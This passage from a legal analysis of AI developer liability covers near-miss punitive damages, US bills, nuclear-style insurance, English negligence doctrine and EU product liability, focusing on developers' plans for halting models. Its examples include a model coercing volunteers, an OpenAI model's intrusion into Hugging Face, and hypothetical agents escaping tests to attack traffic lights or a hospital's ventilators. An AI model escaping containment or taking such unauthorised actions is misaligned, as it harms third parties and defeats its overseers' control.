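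For the developer worth $100 billion, these awards might have to be in the billions, because its expected yearly liability is $900 million less than the expected yearly loss. If the same carelessness also causes a near miss with $10 million of actual damage about once in ten years, the court would need to add $9 billion to each award to make up the difference. The company could pay that, but it could never pay $1 trillion.

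US law makes such an award very difficult. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, while Weil would also allow them for less blameworthy conduct. The Constitution also limits the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid, and a $9 billion award would be 900 times the $10 million in compensation.

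The Court has been more flexible when the conduct could have done much more harm than it did. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages partly because the defendant's dishonest scheme, which caused only $19,000 of actual loss, could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm must be harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not in court. Most of the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be in court.

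Another objection is that nobody knows how close a given accident came to disaster. A model that coerces volunteers may be a few mistakes away from causing one, or it may be incapable of doing so. Large awards would also strengthen the incentive for secrecy that Ramakrishnan describes. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were responsible for the July intrusion, but it might have hesitated if the admission had exposed it to a claim for billions of dollars. A rule like Weil's would therefore need to reward companies that report near misses promptly.

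Punitive damages for near misses would make a developer's plan for halting its system matter more in court, even under strict liability. The award would depend on how likely a catastrophe had been, and only a developer with such a plan could try to show that the plan would have stopped the system long before a catastrophe.

### Bills that would change what claimants must prove

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. Under the bill, as summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), frontier developers would be strictly liable when their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The stated aim in the bill's text is a remedy "without proving negligence,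 defect, or absence of human control" (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Victims could sue individually or as a class, and each developer in the chain that produced the model could have to pay the full sum and then recover a share from the others. A company that publishes a model's weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving modified versions. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their business customers, and they could not argue in their defence that the model acted on its own. Ramakrishnan notes that California has already abolished that defence.

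The harm could come from a single event or build up over any 12 months. The 12-month provision might cover chatbot cases like the Raines', but the families would apparently have to show that the same model had caused at least 100 deaths in a year, which would be much harder than proving one. The threshold also has the odd effect that victims' families would have to prove negligence or rely on some other existing law after 99 deaths but not after 100, the reverse of the effect under Illinois's SB 3444.

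The Future of Life Institute argues that a catastrophe could be too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. But strict liability doesn't change how much money the developer has. The bill mainly addresses the difficulty of proving claims, although holding several developers responsible adds somewhat to the funds available.

A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) uses products liability instead. To decide whether a model is defective, courts would consider its human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and its testing before release. A halt plan could be relevant to all three.

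Rhode Island's S0358, a 2025 Senate bill that did not pass that year, would make developers strictly liable to non-users when a model does something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it. The bill is harsher than Ramakrishnan's similar malfunction doctrine, which still lets the developer defend itself by convincing the jury that it was careful. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son was the ChatGPT user, could use a law like this, but the Raines could not, because Adam was a user himself.

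The furthest-reaching proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a plan for mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The bill's three sponsors, one of them a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

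*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It does not mention needing to prove carelessness, which suggests strict liability. The intrusion into Hugging Face would be an obvious example. A shooting in which the killer used a chatbot for advice would fit less well, because the killer committed the harmful act.

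The draft would also let a federal agency require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, which would be close to a legally binding halt plan. If a developer broke its limits and a criminal then misused the model, the victims could cite the violation in an ordinary negligence claim. Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

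| Proposal | What the claimant would have to prove | Would a halt plan matter more or less in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, strict liability bill | The model caused catastrophic harm | Less, once the harm reaches the threshold |
| Future of Life Institute, products liability bill | The model was defective and caused the harm | More, because safety protocols help decide whether it was defective |
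| Rhode Island S0358 | The model injured a non-user by conduct that would be wrongful in a person | Less, because the court would judge the model's conduct and not the company's |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended action by the model harmed a third party | Less for those claims, but more for misuse if the agency has set limits |

Other members of Congress want to make suing easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring claims against developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

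Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill based on products liability, a deployer (a business that puts the model to use) could take the developer's place in a lawsuit if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. This would help people injured by a small start-up's model, but few deployers could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The substitution would not change what the claimant has to prove, so a halt plan would matter as much as before. The bill might have a bigger effect before any lawsuit, because a bank that could end up paying for a developer's mistakes has good reason to ask about the developer's safety plan before signing a contract.

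### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. An accident might cost far more than any utility or insurer could pay, and companies were unwilling to build reactors while they faced unlimited liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability.

Each large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In exchange, after a serious accident the industry gives up several defences, including the argument that it was not at fault.

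The system worked well after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers paid out about $71 million. It has never faced a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 would cost about $190 billion. Sixteen billion dollars would cover less than a tenth of that.

A cap makes payment more certain but weakens the incentive to take care. With a $16 billion cap, the developer in the earlier example would bear 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss instead of 10%. In the nuclear industry, strict licensing and inspection partly make up for this. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, because each must help pay for the others' accidents. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so a shared fund would have to take much more from each. Five developers contributing $10 billion each would cover only 5% of that $1 trillion loss.

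Cristian Trout applies this model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout proposes making only frontier developers liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Their liability would be strict but limited, and they would have to insure against it. When only one company is responsible, victims know whom to sue and insurers don't have to cover the same risk several times.

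Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators. To set premiums, they would have to study how an AI catastrophe might happen. They could then monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules, as Trout argues nuclear insurers have done. Trout regards this as a supplement to regulation.

Under this system a halt plan would matter less in court, since the claimant would not need to prove carelessness. It could matter a great deal to the insurer, which could refuse to cover a developer without a plan or charge it more, and could send someone to watch a practice shutdown. The insurer could take these steps before anyone was hurt, when courts can rarely act.

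However, private insurers may be unable to cover the worst outcomes, as Anthropic has warned its investors. In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Since developers could never pay for such harm afterwards, they would have to pay the government a yearly fee in advance, based on the risk they create.

In the earlier example, the fee for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss would be $1 billion a year. A safety programme that cut the risk by a tenth would reduce the fee by $100 million, so if the programme cost $50 million, the developer would buy it even without the threat of a lawsuit. The same reasoning would apply to a halt plan if the government believed the plan would work.

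The fee would be hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. But there is no record of AI catastrophes to check their answers against. If the experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 1,000, the programme would reduce the fee by only $10 million, and the developer would not buy it.

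## England and the European Union

Most of the American proposals would change the law for AI before courts have said much about it. English lawyers have been more inclined to think that their existing law will be adequate. The European Union proposed new rules of evidence for negligence claims over AI and withdrew them in 2025, but its new law on defective products contains similar rules.

### The UK taskforce's statement

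The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group, backed by the Ministry of Justice, that explains how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by six barristers (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement is not law, and there were very few English cases on AI for it to draw on. But a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

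The taskforce expects companies in the supply chain to settle most liability among themselves by contract. An injured person who has no contract with any of them will usually have to sue in negligence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to harm from AI failures.

Whether a company owes a duty depends partly on its place in the supply chain. *AI Liability*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty with or without the software. The company that built the scan-reading tool may also owe one if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for a radiologist to spot, and harmful. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could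 not foresee, but *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that it may owe one where both the use and the harm are foreseeable.

The taskforce also distinguishes harm by an AI acting autonomously from misuse by a bad actor, and Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusions on both. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability for misuse is unlikely unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the company failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when it should have.

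On that view, a claim like the one Hugging Face could have brought would start well in England, at least on foreseeability.

### How an English court decides whether there is a duty

For years many English judges thought they had to apply a three-part test to every negligence claim. They took it from *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), in which a company bought shares in another after reading its inaccurate audited accounts. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the auditors owed no duty to investors. Lord Bridge mentioned three ingredients of a duty of care: the harm is foreseeable, the parties have a sufficiently close relationship ("proximity"), and it is fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty.

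The Supreme Court corrected this reading in *Robinson (Appellant) v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police (Respondent)*. Two police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield had fallen on Elizabeth Robinson, a frail woman of 76. The Court of Appeal applied the three-part test and held that the police owed her no duty of care. Reed (2018) wrote that applying the test was a mistake, because Lord Bridge had been arguing against a single test for all cases.

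Under *Robinson*, a judge first asks whether earlier cases have already settled whether a duty of care exists. They have established that motorists owe a duty to other road users and manufacturers owe one to consumers, so courts need not reconsider whether those duties are fair. If the situation is new, the judge looks for the closest decided cases and extends the law in small steps. The judge considers whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable only at this stage. Robinson won because the police officers had injured her themselves, and long-established law already imposed a duty of care in such cases.

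This method makes the choice of comparison very important in an AI case. A claimant will compare the developer with a motorist, who owes a duty of care to every other road user. The developer will argue that general-purpose AI is new and that English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited class of people. *Caparo* is unfavourable to anyone who loses money after relying on a developer's published safety report, because the auditors in that case had also published information that strangers might use.

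### Making matters worse

English law, like California law, generally imposes no duty to protect other people from harm. In a case about black ice, the UK Supreme Court explained when such a duty does arise.

Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded off an icy road in Buckinghamshire and waved at other drivers to slow down. The police arrived, put out a "slow" sign and swept up the debris. They then took the sign away and left, although the road was still icy. Less than half an hour later, another car skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers. A disciplinary tribunal found all three officers guilty of misconduct.

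In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, Leggatt and Burrows (2024) still rejected the claim by Tindall's widow. They called the police officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public, but held that the officers had owed her husband no duty of care. The officers had not made the road more dangerous than if they had never come. She argued that they had, because Kendall would otherwise have gone on warning drivers, but nothing suggested that the officers knew or should have known what he had been doing.

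The judges compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. They give the example of a driver who parks on a hill without putting on the handbrake, so that the car rolls down and hits another. The driver has made matters worse and owes a duty of care, because there would have been no collision without the driving, even though failing to put on the handbrake looks like an omission.

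As an exception to the general rule, a defendant may have to protect someone if it has assumed responsibility for that person's safety or controls the person who does the harm. In *Dorset Yacht v. Home Office* (1970), prison officers left young offenders unsupervised on an island, and the offenders damaged a yacht while escaping. The House of Lords held that the officers owed the yacht's owners a duty.

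A defendant can also be liable for creating a source of danger that someone else sets off. In *Haynes v. Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street, and a boy threw a stone at the horses. They bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The court held the van's owners liable, even though the horses would not have bolted if the boy had left them alone.

### A missing halt plan in an English court

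Suppose a developer in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, tests an agent's ability to hack. The developer has no halt plan, public or private. The agent escapes the test environment and interferes with a town's traffic lights, and a car hits a cyclist.

If the cyclist's lawyers complain that the developer never published a plan, the developer will call this a failure to protect her and cite *Tindall*. It will ask the court to strike out the claim, the English equivalent of a motion to dismiss. The police won *Tindall* this way, before trial. The cyclist might then lose without seeing any of the developer's internal documents.

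The claimant's lawyers should base her case on the test rather than the missing plan. The lights would have worked if the developer had never run the test, so the developer made matters worse. A rule for stopping the test is then a precaution that forms part of a dangerous activity, like using the handbrake on a car. The developer owes the ordinary duty not to injure people, and the missing plan is evidence that it breached that duty.

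The word "published" adds almost nothing to this claim, as in the American cases. Kierans and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger in England as a claim about careless testing than about what developers disclose.

The cyclist's claim is much weaker if the developer has released the model and a criminal uses it to attack the lights, because she would then need one of the exceptions. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer creates a source of danger by releasing a model without suitable safeguards despite knowing what harm misuse could do, but it expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes.

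*AI Liability* questions that comparison, because one misused model could do far more damage than one knife. It also cites *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which a company sold a ship that was likely to end up in a Bangladeshi breaking yard with dangerous working practices. A worker there fell to his death. The Court of Appeal let his widow's claim continue because it was at least arguable that the seller owed him a duty. The "obviously dangerous" exception may also matter more than the taskforce expects, because developers often describe their own models as dangerous.

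### Promises, silence and misleading statements

A public promise to halt would rarely create a duty by itself. In *Michael v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the emergency number because her former partner was coming back to kill her. The call handler said only that the call would go to the local police force, who arrived too late. The Supreme Court held that this was not an assumption of responsibility for her safety. In *Kent v. Griffiths* (2000), the ambulance service did owe a patient a duty, because call handlers had repeatedly told her that an ambulance would arrive within minutes. A safety policy addressed to the whole world contains no assurance as specific as those in *Kent*.

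English courts are also reluctant to impose liability for abandoned precautions. In *Gorringe v. Calderdale* (2004), a council had once painted "slow" on the road before a sharp crest, and the word had worn away. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to repaint it. A claimant who had relied on the old precaution, as the sailors relied on the Coast Guard's lighthouse, could fare better under American undertaking law. An English claimant would similarly have the best chance if she could show that she was given a specific assurance and relied on it.

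English law treats misleading information differently from silence. In *Darnley v. Croydon Health Services* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court treated the wrong answer as conduct that could cause injury, so the hospital owed him a duty of care. If a developer wrongly told a hospital that its AI agent could not access live equipment, a patient injured as a result could rely on *Darnley*. The general public could not easily do so, because the receptionist in *Darnley* was speaking to one patient about his own treatment.

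The taskforce suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has been sending safety updates. This seems to penalise careful developers. *AI Liability* acknowledges the problem but argues that withholding updates would be riskier, because it makes an accident more likely and would look careless if a duty existed anyway.

### The asbestos exception

English law normally requires but-for causation, but the House of Lords made an exception in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002). The claims concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several careless employers had exposed them to asbestos dust. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust had caused the disease.

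If a worker had spent equal time with three careless employers, the chance that any particular one had caused his illness would be about 33%. He had to show a chance above 50%, so he would have lost against each of them, even though at least one had certainly caused it. The Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

The *Fairchild* exception could apply if agents from three developers had all escaped into a hospital's network and nobody could tell which had switched off a patient's ventilator. The taskforce thinks a model's opacity might lead a court to approach causation differently. But courts have applied the exception only in personal injury cases, and narrowly even there. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer owed only its share of the damages. Parliament reversed that only for mesothelioma, so an AI claimant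 might have to recover a third of the damages from each developer.

The *Fairchild* exception fits a missing halt plan badly. The Lords relaxed the usual causation rule in that case because no evidence could have settled the question. When a halt plan is missing, the question is whether managers with a plan would have stopped the test in time. Emails and witnesses can help to answer that, although the evidence may be thin.

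A more modest rule would probably help the cyclist more. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had not measured the noise its crew worked in, which made a sailor's deafness harder to prove. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view the claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made the case difficult to prove. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would apply this to AI companies that did not keep records they should have kept. If a careful developer would have logged the agent's actions and recorded why it let the test continue, but this one did not, a judge could resolve doubts in the cyclist's favour.

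### The EU's withdrawn directive

English claimants can usually obtain the other side's relevant documents once a case is under way. Claimants in much of continental Europe have far narrower rights to such documents, so they might never find out whether a developer had a halt plan. The European Commission tried to address this in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, a broader category that includes negligence.

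The first device, disclosure, let someone injured by a "high-risk" AI system ask its provider for evidence and, if the provider refused, go to court, even before suing for damages. The claimant had to show that the claim was plausible. The court could then order whatever disclosure was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.

The second was a presumption of fault. If a company disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the company showed otherwise. Once fault was proved or presumed, the court could also presume that it had caused what the AI system did. The claimant still had to prove that the system's output caused the injury.

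Suppose the traffic-light accident happened in Lyon, and the developer refused to disclose its rules for stopping tests. If the disclosure requirements covered the agent, a court could order the developer to hand over those rules. If it still refused, the court would presume it had been careless on that point, which would leave it worse off than disclosing a mediocre plan.

A developer that obeyed the order and revealed that it had no plan would face no such presumption. The cyclist would still have to persuade the court that the law required a plan. The proposal defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law, and it left the content of most of those standards to other laws. Kierans and colleagues borrowed this definition of a duty of care.

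The limit on disclosure was a bigger problem for her. The disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, which the EU's AI Act lists by use, such as medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure. An experimental general-purpose agent that attacks traffic lights by accident would probably not count, so the rules would not have covered the frontier developer's files. The presumption linking fault to the agent's behaviour could still have helped her, but only if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove.

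The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Fault-based claims in the EU therefore still depend on each country's rules of evidence. A claimant can at least cite the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, so its role in a lawsuit would resemble that of NIST's halt action.

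### What the new Product Liability Directive keeps

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they do not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

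Both measures from the withdrawn proposal remain in a changed form. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain a disclosure order, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | The company's fault | A defective product |
| Disclosure orders | Only for high-risk AI systems | For any product, including software |
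| Presumption if the company withholds evidence | It broke the relevant duty of care | The product was defective |
| Further help for the claimant | A presumed link between the fault and the AI's output | A presumed defect after an obvious malfunction |
| A model that escapes before release | Covered, but with disclosure orders only if it was high-risk | Usually not covered |

The presumption after an obvious malfunction resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is probably true. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

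As under other strict liability rules, a halt plan matters less here. The developer could still have to disclose it in litigation, along with the test results that should have triggered it. Those results might show that the model was unsafe. They would also weaken one of the few defences, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that had published warnings about the same behaviour would struggle to use that defence.

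The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It also does little for individuals when a model escapes from a test, because a company has a defence if it never put the product on the market. The cyclist in Lyon would have to prove fault under French law, without the help in proving causation that the Commission had proposed.

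The UK has left the EU and does not have to adopt the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability for defective products, but Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the act. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is to review the question. Until Parliament changes the act, someone in England injured by a chatbot or AI agent will usually have to prove negligence, even if the system was already on sale.
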